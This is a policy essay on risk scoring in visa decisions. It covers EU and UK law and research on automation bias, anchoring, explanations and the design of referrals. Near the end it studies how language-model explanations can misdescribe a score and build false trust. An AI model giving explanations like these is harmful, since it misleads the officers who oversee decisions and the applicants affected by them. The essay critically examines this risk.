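The profiles still rely on asylum claims and refusals for deception. They leave out overstaying because the Home Office does not trust its data on who has left the country. Visit visa officers must judge whether an applicant will leave on time, but CARS sorts people partly by how officers treated similar applicants and hardly at all by how often similar visitors overstayed. The department could correct this with reliable exit records, but it has published none since 2020.

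Applications in the complex queue don't always get a more thorough examination. Of the 29,402 student applications that CARS marked as complex between March 2024 and April 2025, 43% had no additional checks or interview. Officers approved 69% of all 29,402 and refused 23%. Tuckett gives no matching refusal rate for non-complex student applications, and comparing the two rates would raise the same problem as the red and green figures.

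Where staff did ask for checks, they often learned nothing. Over 18 months, 36,263 requests to verify documents for visit visas received no reply. After about six days without a reply, staff recorded the document as "unable to verify" and the officer decided on the remaining evidence. An applicant can't control whether her bank replies, and in the non-complex queue she would usually not have needed a reply. Some officers also said they could meet their daily targets only by skipping checks that might have been useful.

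Inspectors also checked for the opposite error by reviewing 100 files of people who had received visas and then overstayed. In 69 of them, officers had made no additional checks. Without the same figure for visitors who went home, this can't show that more checks would have caught the overstayers, but some applications that a system passes with little scrutiny do merit refusal.

### When the law treats a score as a decision

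The EU Court of Justice considered a similar question about credit in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant on how likely they were to repay, and a lender then refused the loan. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score. The agency explained its method only in outline and argued that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case.

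The Court treated the score as the decision if the lender drew strongly on it, because the applicant could otherwise be left without an explanation. The lender could not explain the score, and the agency would not have to, because it had not officially made a decision.

An applicant with a red rating would find it hard to use this reasoning. Officers in Croydon approved about half of the visit applications rated red, so a court might well conclude that they did not draw strongly on the rating. The approval rate isn't conclusive, because the applicants who succeeded may have had to overcome a presumption against them. Green ratings look much closer to the credit scores in *SCHUFA*, but people who received visas have no reason to sue.

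She could argue instead that the referral was the decision. A delay that makes her miss a funeral might be significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. *SCHUFA* doesn't settle this, since the score there led to a refusal, not a longer wait. The case also involved two organisations, whereas a visa authority usually produces the score and makes the decision itself. The same gap can still exist within one authority if its officers don't know how the tool works. British courts don't have to follow the judgment, which came after the UK left the EU.

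The AI Act sets a lower threshold, because a tool can be high-risk without deciding anything. The AI Act Service Desk classifies flags that send a named person for further checks as high-risk, even when a human makes the final assessment. One of its examples is software that ranks visa applicants by predicted overstay risk, using nationality and similar characteristics, and places some groups on an intensive track. The British streaming tool closely resembles this example.

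The exemption for administrative sorting is narrow. It covers software that directs applicants from a particular country to a fixed fee set by an agreement, but not a tool that determines which procedural track an application follows. The Act itself also denies the exemption to any listed system that profiles people. Canada's tiers would be hard to fit within the exemption for the same reasons.

The AI Act Service Desk doesn't state whether its examples are draft or final guidance. Either way, they don't bind the Court of Justice, which makes the final ruling on what the Act means. High-risk status brings the oversight duties described earlier, but it doesn't ban a queue or make a referral a decision.

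If an EU consulate ran a system like CARS, the system's secret profiles and choice of officer would probably rule out the exemption. But the system might fall outside the Act, because a database that applies rules written by staff may not count as AI. If AI had produced the risk indicators that the database applies, the two together would count. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind, including by systems that aren't AI. To rely on *SCHUFA*, however, the applicant would need evidence of how strongly officers drew on the result.

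## Whether a bare score changes what officers decide

Leyla's officer might sincerely deny that the score of 64 affected the refusal, because people often can't tell how much a number has influenced them. Researchers have therefore compared decisions made with and without a score by pathologists, job centre staff and child protection workers, using either the same cases or randomly chosen groups of similar ones. But there appears to be no published controlled study of how border or visa officers respond to a risk score, so any conclusion about them depends on how closely their work resembles these other jobs.

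### How a number can affect a judgment

*Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Suppose that Leyla's officer would have put her risk of overstaying at 20% from the documents alone. The officer reads the score as a 64% risk and settles on 42%, having moved 22 of the 44 points towards the score. Researchers would call this a *weight of advice* of 0.5, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and another study in which family doctors moved slightly more than halfway towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk.

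Giving the score moderate weight can change many decisions. If the officer refuses anyone whose risk she puts above 40%, the score changes her decision on Leyla from approval to refusal. At a weight of 0.5, she refuses every applicant with a score of 64 whose risk she would otherwise have put above 16%, and approves every applicant with a score of 12 whose risk she would otherwise have put below 68%.

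An officer should move her estimate towards the score if the score reflects good evidence that she lacks. Going halfway is often reasonable when the score is independent of her own estimate. Leyla's score may not be independent, because it may depend on the age and occupation that the officer has already read on the form.

A score can also lead an officer to stop looking for evidence too early. If the score is high and she has one doubt about the application, she may feel that she has enough to refuse it and not write to the employer again. If the score is low, she may not look closely at the bank statement.

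Confirmation bias, which worried Bolt, affects how an officer interprets the evidence she does read. If the letter from Leyla's employer doesn't mention her job, an officer who has just seen a score of 64 may take the omission as a sign that the employer doesn't expect her back. If the score were 12, the same officer might assume that the writer didn't think to mention it.

An officer who fears blame may follow a score even if she doesn't believe it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a 2025 report, notes that officials may follow a computer's advice in order to reduce their own responsibility. If Leyla gets her visa and overstays, a supervisor can find the 64 in her file and ask why the officer ignored it. Officers already have a reason to refuse when in doubt, and a written warning in the file strengthens it.

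Lack of time can have the same result. Reading a score takes a second, while checking a bank statement takes several minutes, so an officer with a daily target saves the most time by skipping the evidence that might contradict the score. More time would help this officer but would do little for one who fears her supervisor.

### Why a number alone is hard to dispute

Like the risk indicator that flagged Leyla, the score of 64 doesn't describe anything she did, so the officer can't check it against a document. Her going home on time wouldn't prove the score wrong either, because a 64% risk means that 36 in every 100 similar travellers do go home on time. An analyst could discover that the scores were too high by comparing thousands of them with later overstays, but an officer with one file can't.

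The officer also can't tell how to combine the score with new evidence. Suppose the employer now confirms that Leyla's job is open. If the model already counted stable employment in Leyla's favour, lowering the risk again would count it twice. If the model had no information about her employment, the officer should lower the risk. The officer can't tell from the score which is true.

A score's scale can mislead. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in Douglas County, Colorado, that scores children from 1 to 20 on their risk of entering care within two years. A child with the maximum score had a 35% chance of entering care. The tool displays this percentage beside the score, and without it 20 out of 20 would look close to certain.

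Researchers distinguish two errors that people make with such tools. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong output, as Leyla's officer would if she refused a sound application because of the 64. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as an officer in the general queue would if she overlooked a forged bank statement because the applicant had a low score. Errors of commission mostly harm applicants, and errors of omission mostly harm the state. Staff who are good at noticing risks that a tool missed may still be poor at clearing people it wrongly flagged.

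### Experiments with and without advice

The idea of automation bias comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the aid monitored the instruments less well than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them.

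Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review covered studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency about automated systems from adopting advice without checking it, and attributed both to how people divide their attention. A later analysis of medical studies, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, found that wrong advice from a computer made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely.

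In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later they judged the images again, this time with an AI's estimate beside each one. They had limited time for half of the images in each round.

The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But reversals, in which an expert who had been right alone accepted a wrong AI estimate, occurred at a rate of about 7%. In a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's number had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. Time pressure did not make reversals more frequent, but it increased the AI's influence and the size of the resulting errors. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

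Nobody did the task a second time without the AI, so some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. The experiment is still more relevant to visa decisions than a flight simulation is, because professionals saw a bare number and estimated the same quantity themselves. The experts did better with the AI than without it, which suggests that hiding a good score can make decisions worse.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) reports a stronger effect on people screening CVs. Without AI recommendations, they chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the AI favoured either group, their choices closely followed its recommendations, however large the bias.

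Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people generally defer to algorithms and whether they show *selective adherence*, following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Participants in their Dutch experiments saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

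A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found neither general deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the officials were unusually alert to discrimination. The experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results.

These experiments suggest that people don't give an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's. A score could still affect decisions, because people might be influenced equally by both. If Leyla's officer defers to a score, it doesn't help her that the officer would have deferred just as much to a colleague. The stereotyping result would be more worrying if it held for visa officers, because the same score could then count more against an applicant of one nationality than against an applicant of another.

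The mixed results may depend partly on who took part in the studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used specialists on tasks that suited their jobs. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who had no stake in the decisions and wanted to finish quickly. Visa officers are specialists, but a daily target also gives them a reason to hurry.

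### A score that changed the effort instead

Most of these experiments measured the final answer. A score can also change how much work an official puts into a case. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) found this at employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. The experiment covered 3,183 newly registered job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. Caseworkers first recorded their own predictions of how long each job seeker would be out of work, then saw an algorithm's prediction in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

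The canton wanted caseworkers to give early help to people at risk of long unemployment. Instead, caseworkers were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month with people who the algorithm predicted would find work soon, and these people left unemployment faster. The effect was largest where the caseworker had also expected a short spell of unemployment.

Arni and Körtner think caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. If someone with a favorable prediction is still unemployed months later, a supervisor may conclude that the caseworker did too little. When the prediction was unfavorable, the caseworker can say the case was difficult. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers inferred the motive from what caseworkers did.

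A visa officer would probably have the same motive when a score is high. She has the power to refuse, so the case most likely to embarrass her is an overstay by someone the model had flagged. A careful officer might respond by asking Leyla's employer one more question, but a less careful one could refuse her to avoid the risk.

### Child protection staff and wrong scores

Green named the child protection staff in Allegheny County as an exception to his criticism of human oversight. They answer a hotline and decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Their tool scored each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would enter care reached 18, the report also got a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

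A technical fault then gave the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of real entries, so some displayed scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with staff decisions on 11,802 reports.

| What staff saw | What the correct score was | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
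| "Mandatory" label | Any | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Too low for the label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher than the one on the screen | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |

Among reports with a score of 11 to 15, staff were about twice as likely to investigate when the score was too low. They must have noticed the danger in the call itself or in government records. The social workers who visited these families often agreed, accepting more than half of them for services, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in the same score range.

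Staff were less successful at catching scores that were too high, the error that matters most to Leyla. They still investigated 57% of the reports wrongly labeled "mandatory", though some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, and the approval rule discouraged staff from deciding not to investigate. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable sign that staff discounted scores that were too high. The results give much clearer evidence that staff avoided errors of omission than errors of commission.

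A wrongly calculated score can also be easier to catch than a wrong prediction. Allegheny's staff could often catch the fault because they had access to the correct records. If Leyla's score is correctly calculated but she is one of the 36 in 100 who would go home, her file may contain nothing that contradicts the score.

### Teams that used a score without obeying it

A randomised trial in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) gives stronger evidence that officials can use a score well. Child protection teams in an American county could consult a score from 1 to 20 for some reported families but not for others. The trial had a sample of 4,681, and teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both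 groups.

The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that they spent less effort piecing together a family's history and more on what the score left out, such as a recent change in the household. The score also seems to have reduced excessive investigation of low-risk Black children, although only 4% of the sample was Black. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have alone.

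Staff had some context for the score because they understood what kinds of data went into it. They also worked in teams of about five, so a colleague could challenge someone who gave the score too much weight. The tool was most useful in the more complex cases, including those where staff were uncertain.

In Douglas County, researchers recorded teams as they discussed 207 reports, some with access to the score and some without. Eiermann and colleagues found that staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, staff attributed the difference to the algorithm's emphasis on old records or its lack of information about the circumstances. The researchers identified only two times when a high score changed a decision.

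Recordings capture only what people say, so they can't show whether seeing a score of 19 first made someone more alarmed by the details of the report. Snow's interviews in *From satisficing to artificing* have a similar limitation. Officials most often described combining a tool with their own judgment, and rarely described deferring to it, but people find it hard to notice anchoring in themselves.

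*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper, gives a less favourable account. It compares American child protection agencies before and after they adopted algorithms, using national data from 2010 to 2023. Adoption did not increase investigations, and the share in which investigators confirmed abuse or neglect fell substantially. *Routinized Deference* argues that staff under time pressure defaulted to the algorithm's recommendation, but agency statistics can't show that directly. In Allegheny, by contrast, social workers accepted 21% of investigated reports for services after the tool was introduced, up from 18%.

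### Officials who depart from scores

Green's evidence included judges who overrode risk tools, but judges can also catch some wrong recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in Maryland, where human errors had made some sentencing recommendations too high or too low. Judges tended to discount those that were too high, but were more likely to accept a mistakenly low recommendation for a violent offence. Like the Allegheny staff, they caught one kind of error better than the other.

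Judges can also follow a recommendation to avoid blame. Arni and Körtner describe research by Albright on bail decisions, in which a recommendation to release a defendant protected the judge from blame if the defendant committed another offence. Such a recommendation can therefore make a judge more willing to release someone. A visa model that only flags risk would protect an officer from blame for refusing an application, but not for approving one.

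The closest evidence from immigration work comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose officers decide whom to detain. *The Human Factor* (2019) examines officers' written disagreements with a risk classification between 2012 and 2016. Officers were more likely to disagree with a low-risk classification than with a high-risk one. Their caseloads and outside events, including elections, also affected their decisions.

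These officers did not generally defer to the tool, but when they disagreed with it, they mostly did so to migrants' disadvantage. They may have known about dangers that the classification missed, and the study was not an experiment. Even so, the study weakens the assumption that officers who are free to reject a score will use that freedom to protect migrants.

### How visa work differs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Visa officers differ from the staff in these studies on several of these factors.

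One difference is that Allegheny's staff had more evidence to consult. They had the call and hundreds of pieces of government data about the people involved, while Leyla's officer has a form, some documents and a few databases. Much of the evidence that could contradict a high score is in another country, with an employer or bank that may not reply. The officer is therefore less likely to find out when a score is wrong.

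Experience of deciding cases without scores may matter too. Allegheny's staff had learned to decide cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined later would do as well. A consulate that has used scores for a decade may have few officers who have worked without them.

Border guards can struggle to spot manipulated passport photos. The University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* describes tests with morphed photos, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the document. When guards could compare the suspect photo with a trusted live picture, they were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% for specialists in comparing faces and 50% for guessing. The tests did not involve a risk score, and detecting a morph is a different skill from predicting an overstay. But an officer who is unsure of their judgment has more reason to rely on a tool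 and less chance of noticing when it is wrong.

Time alone doesn't explain why some staff used scores well. The teams in Grimon and Mills's trial also had only minutes for each decision, but several people shared the job of looking things up. A visa officer usually reads a file alone, often with a daily target to meet. The experiment with pathologists suggests that this time pressure would increase the score's influence.

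It is harder to say how the type of task affects the officer. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly found too much trust in AI for diagnosis and too much distrust of it for predicting what people will do. The officer has to predict Leyla's behaviour, so that pattern would make excessive trust less of a concern for visas. But the 2025 survey found that most of the studies reporting automation bias involved predictions, which are difficult to check.

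Officials in child protection also learn more about their mistakes than border officers do. A visit to a harmless family will often show that nothing is wrong, and a child in danger whom they ignore may end up in hospital. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that making people answer for their decisions reduces automation bias. That would help Leyla only if her officer also had to answer for wrongful refusals.

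Child protection staff were also making a different kind of decision: whom to investigate, which is closer to referring Leyla's file than to refusing it. A wrong score could lead to an unnecessary and distressing visit, but somebody would then gather more evidence before deciding what to do, whereas a visa refusal normally ends the case. The favourable results are therefore better evidence for using a score to select files than for showing it to the officer who may refuse them.

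A visa authority could use practice files to test directly whether a bare score changes officers' decisions. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. The authority could similarly give officers the same visa files with no score, a score of 12 or a score of 64. If officers would refuse 20% of the files without a score and 27% with a score of 64, about 570 independent decisions in each group would give the test a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. The test would need more decisions if each officer decided many files, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Officers would also have little fear of blame when deciding practice files, so the test might underestimate how often they follow a high score in real cases.

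## Whether reasons attached to a score improve officers' decisions

Reasons attached to Leyla's score of 64 might give her officer something to check, but people use "reasons" to mean three things: how the model weighed its inputs, the fact or rule behind a flag, and the officer's own grounds for a refusal.

A *feature attribution* shows how much each input raised or lowered a score. If the average applicant scores 30, an attribution for Leyla might add 14 points for her city, 12 for her age and 8 for her occupation, bringing her to 64. This could help an analyst notice that the model relies too heavily on where people live, but it is less useful to the officer. The officer can confirm that Leyla is a 29-year-old pharmacist, but nothing in the file shows whether being 29 should add 12 points.

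A fact behind a flag, such as a match with a list of stolen passports, is easier to test.

The officer's legal grounds for a refusal are the findings the law requires, such as reasonable doubts about Leyla's intention to leave. The officer has to reach these findings from the whole file. The 14 points for Leyla's city summarise how other people behaved, so they can't replace a finding about Leyla.

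### One flag with and without reasons

Suppose Leyla spent ten days in Rome in May 2026, and the border database shows her entry but not her exit. The consulate's software refers her new application to an officer because of the missing exit. The officer could receive either a score alone or a referral that gives reasons.

| Item | Bare score | Reasons-bearing referral |
|---|---|---|
| Fact alleged | None | No recorded exit after Leyla's visa expired on 18 May 2026 |
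| Source and date | None | Border database, with an entry at Rome on 4 May; search made on 5 October 2026 |
| Rule triggered | Score of 60 or more (Leyla has 64) | Refer anyone with no exit recorded within three days of the visa's expiry |
| Known error rate | None | 50 of the 200 flags in last year's audit were wrong |
| What would rebut it | None | A boarding pass, an entry stamp from home, or proof of being at work in late May |
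| Checks not made | None | Departures by ferry, exits on another passport, Leyla's present job |

The wording of the alleged fact matters. The database contains no exit record for Leyla, which could mean that she overstayed or that a passport scanner failed. Writing "overstayed" in the referral would have presented the first explanation to the officer as fact.

The officer writes to Leyla, who sends a boarding pass for 14 May and a payslip for the rest of the month. The officer dismisses the flag and reports the faulty record so it doesn't cause another referral next year. If the officer had seen only the score of 64, she could have asked for "more evidence", but Leyla would have had to guess what to send.

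Auditors found that a quarter of the flags were wrong, but the true share may be higher, because they could have counted as overstayers some travellers who left on time but kept no proof. Even if Leyla had overstayed by a week in May, the officer would still have to judge whether she would do it again.

Reasons help less when the flag comes from a risk indicator, because Leyla does fit the description and can't rebut it. But the referral could at least include the fact that only 8 in 100 travellers who fit it overstay.

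### When reasons make errors easier to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. On this view, the missing exit record is a good reason to show an officer because she can investigate it, while the points for Leyla's city are a poor one even if they describe the model perfectly. Fok also thinks that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Predicting whether a tourist will go home is probably one of those tasks.

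*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people catch more of an AI's errors when checking its answers takes little effort. In five studies, 731 participants had to choose the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

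In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route were less likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer. Seeing the route made no clear difference in smaller mazes, which people could solve more easily themselves. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") didn't help even in the large mazes, because following it took nearly as much work as solving the maze. In an exploratory test where the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

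These results support short referrals that direct the officer to the one document she needs to check. They also suggest that officers will check more when mistakes matter to them. But explanations were unusually helpful in the mazes, because every wrong answer had a visible flaw. An officer can't tell a false flag about a missing exit record from a true one until Leyla sends her boarding pass, which may take a week.

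The officer may also read the explanation and skip the source. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open two source documents beside the verdict. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received explanations written by a language model.

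The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used a wrong verdict. The rate was 36% without an explanation, 39% with one that defended the verdict and 32% with one that described the AI's uncertainty. Warren and colleagues think easy access to the evidence kept the explanations from misleading people. In earlier studies they cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside sources. An authority that wants officers to look at a border record should therefore put the record in the referral instead of linking to another database.

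Some participants also trusted evidence more because it contained statistics, even though they didn't know the evidence's source. An officer could likewise trust an error rate without knowing where it came from, so the referral should show how many cases the auditors checked and when.

### When reasons make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation can also persuade people without helping them to check anything. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people. Some participants saw its answer and how confident it was, while others also saw an explanation.

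On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer improved accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, it improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes unaided.

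The quality of the explanations doesn't seem to account for these results. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlights that one of the researchers chose by hand, and these did not do significantly better. Everyone who had the AI's help saw a confidence figure, so for visas the experiment is most relevant to a proposal to keep the score and add reasons.

Later work has reached similar conclusions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further. It also cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

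### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now write a fluent justification for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75% of the cars. Adding a written explanation to the advice raised accuracy by about three percentage points because people accepted correct advice more often, but they became no better at catching wrong advice.

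In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw an argument that the answer was right, and another saw arguments for and against it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model helped people working on law school admission questions accept right answers and recover from wrong ones.

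| Experiment | Explanation added | Acceptance of correct advice | Detection of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Argument for the advice | Up from 70% to 75% | 40% before, 38% after (not significant) |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | Up from 60% to 74% | Down from 46% to 42% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | Up from 60% to 68% | Up from 46% to 53% |
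| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Argument for the answer | Up from 63% to 89% | Up from 28% to 48% |

The law school result is the best evidence in favour of fluent explanations. The task may partly account for it, because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument. But Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people worse at catching errors on the same kind of question, so other factors must also matter.

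Palod and colleagues had only 25 people in each group and report no significance tests, so the gain from presenting both sides is only suggestive. Among participants who said they already knew the answer, those who saw both sides were right 62% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw no explanation. These subgroups were even smaller, but an experienced officer might also do better without a list of arguments.

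An explanation that makes people agree more often will improve accuracy if the advice is usually right. The car buyers gained from agreeing more often because their adviser was right three times out of four. But in the invented queue described earlier, only 14 in every 100 referred applications merited refusal. If persuasive reasons made officers five percentage points more likely to refuse each applicant in that queue, officers would correctly refuse 7 more people and wrongly refuse 43 more for every 1,000 referred.

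### Deciding before seeing the advice

An authority could change when the officer sees the explanation, rather than the explanation itself. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time.

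Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they asked. The table combines the results for these three forcing designs because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between them.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
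|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think helped them resist the AI's wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI, and it didn't improve overall accuracy. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited significantly when the AI was wrong. A consulate can't assume that all its officers enjoy such work, especially at the end of a long day.

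The experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting or asking for advice. Rosbach's pathologists also judged each image alone before they saw the AI's estimate, and some still gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. An officer who decides first has to form her own view, but she can still abandon it too easily.

In a consulate, the officer would first read Leyla's documents and record an inclination to approve, refuse or ask for more evidence, with a sentence explaining why. The officer would open the referral only after doing this, and would have to name the fact that prompted any change of mind.

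If writing down a first view added two minutes to each of 25 files, it would take 50 minutes of an officer's day. An officer who is behind on her target might type anything to get to the next screen. She might also defend a hasty first view because she had already written it down.

### Four ways to show an officer the result

An authority that uses both flags and scores has at least four options.

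| Design | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the output | Direct deference to the score or flag | The officer can't correct a false fact, and may guess the result from her queue |
| Show it after a provisional view | Influence on the officer's first reading of the file | Extra time, and a risk that she gives way afterwards or defends a poor first view |
| Show reasons without a number | Anchoring on a score, and factual errors that nobody can see | Work to keep sources and error rates current, and the loss of any useful information in the score |
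| Show reasons and a number | Confusion about what the number depends on | Anchoring on the score, with reasons that may make it more convincing |

Hiding the output from officers, as Canada does in its visitor visa triage, suits a learned score better than a database hit, because officers may need to ask the traveller about a hit. Leyla's boarding pass, for example, would settle the question of her missing exit record, but only if someone asked for it.

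Database hits therefore suit a combination of the two middle designs, in which the officer forms a provisional view and then sees the alleged fact without a score. This wouldn't make the officer neutral, because a referral that contains only the missing exit record is one-sided even if it is accurate. The software could also list facts in Leyla's favour, such as two earlier trips from which she returned on time, although Palod and colleagues' small study is weak evidence that presenting both sides would help.

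Showing officers both reasons and a score is easier to justify if tests have shown that the score improves their decisions, as the AI's estimates did for Rosbach's pathologists. But more detail can create false confidence. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two separate assessments of each car, one based on its photographs and the other on its specifications. People were more likely to accept the AI's advice when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally likely to be right whether or not they agreed. Disagreement between the assessments didn't change people's decisions.

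Leyla's officer could give too much weight to a referral showing that both a risk indicator and the model had flagged her. If both use her age, city and occupation, their agreement is weak evidence. A referral with several flags should show which of them depend on the same facts.

An authority could compare the four designs on practice files that include some deliberately false flags. It would need to count separately how often officers rejected the false flags and how often they acted on the true ones, because total accuracy can rise even as officers accept more false flags. The test would also have to be large. With 240 people judging 16 cars each, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of at least 3.7 percentage points. Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing online work for small payments, so results from trained officers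 might differ in either direction.

### Reasons copied into refusal letters

A well-written referral also gives a hurried officer text she can copy straight into a refusal. Suppose she copies "no recorded exit after the visa expired" into Leyla's letter without asking Leyla about it. The letter then states as an official finding an allegation that the software had passed on for checking, even though the exit record was missing because of a broken scanner.

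Copying a feature attribution into a letter would be worse. Telling Leyla that her age and city contributed to a high risk score might describe the model accurately, but it would not be an assessment of her circumstances. An officer could also reword the attribution in acceptable legal language, such as "doubts about your intention to leave", without any further evidence. A supervisor would find this harder to detect.

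The British inspections found officers using standard sentences in case notes, so the temptation to reuse text is real. One precaution is to keep the referral and the decision in separate fields and leave the decision field empty. The officer would have to name the document that supports each ground and record any answer the applicant gave. Managers could also review refusals that closely match the wording of a referral, though some of these would be sound, because an officer who has confirmed a fact may have no reason to rephrase it.

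If a language model drafted the letter, matching wording would no longer be a reliable warning sign, because the model could turn the same unverified flag into a different, well-argued paragraph for every applicant. A supervisor would have to read the evidence to find out that the officer had added nothing.

### Explanations that don't match the score

A *post-hoc explanation* is one that software produces after the model has reached its result. It may be accurate, or it may be plausible but misdescribe how the model reached the score. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which different methods of explaining the same prediction often produced conflicting explanations.

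People seem to be poor at telling whether an explanation shows how an AI reached its answer. Palod and colleagues showed one group the text an AI produced while working on a problem, and another group a justification that a separate model wrote afterwards. Participants said the later justification helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the original working. Even the original working may not show how the AI really reached its answer, but the separate model could not have had more information about it.

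Suppose Leyla's score is high mainly because of her city, and the consulate uses a language model to explain it. The explanation it generates from her file is that her employer's letter doesn't confirm that her job would still be open. This is true, and it might even be a good reason to ask another question, but the scoring model never used the letter. The officer now believes that the software found a weakness in Leyla's evidence, when her score was based mainly on where she lives. If her employer then confirms the job, the officer may think that the reason for the high score has been resolved, although the score would still be 64.

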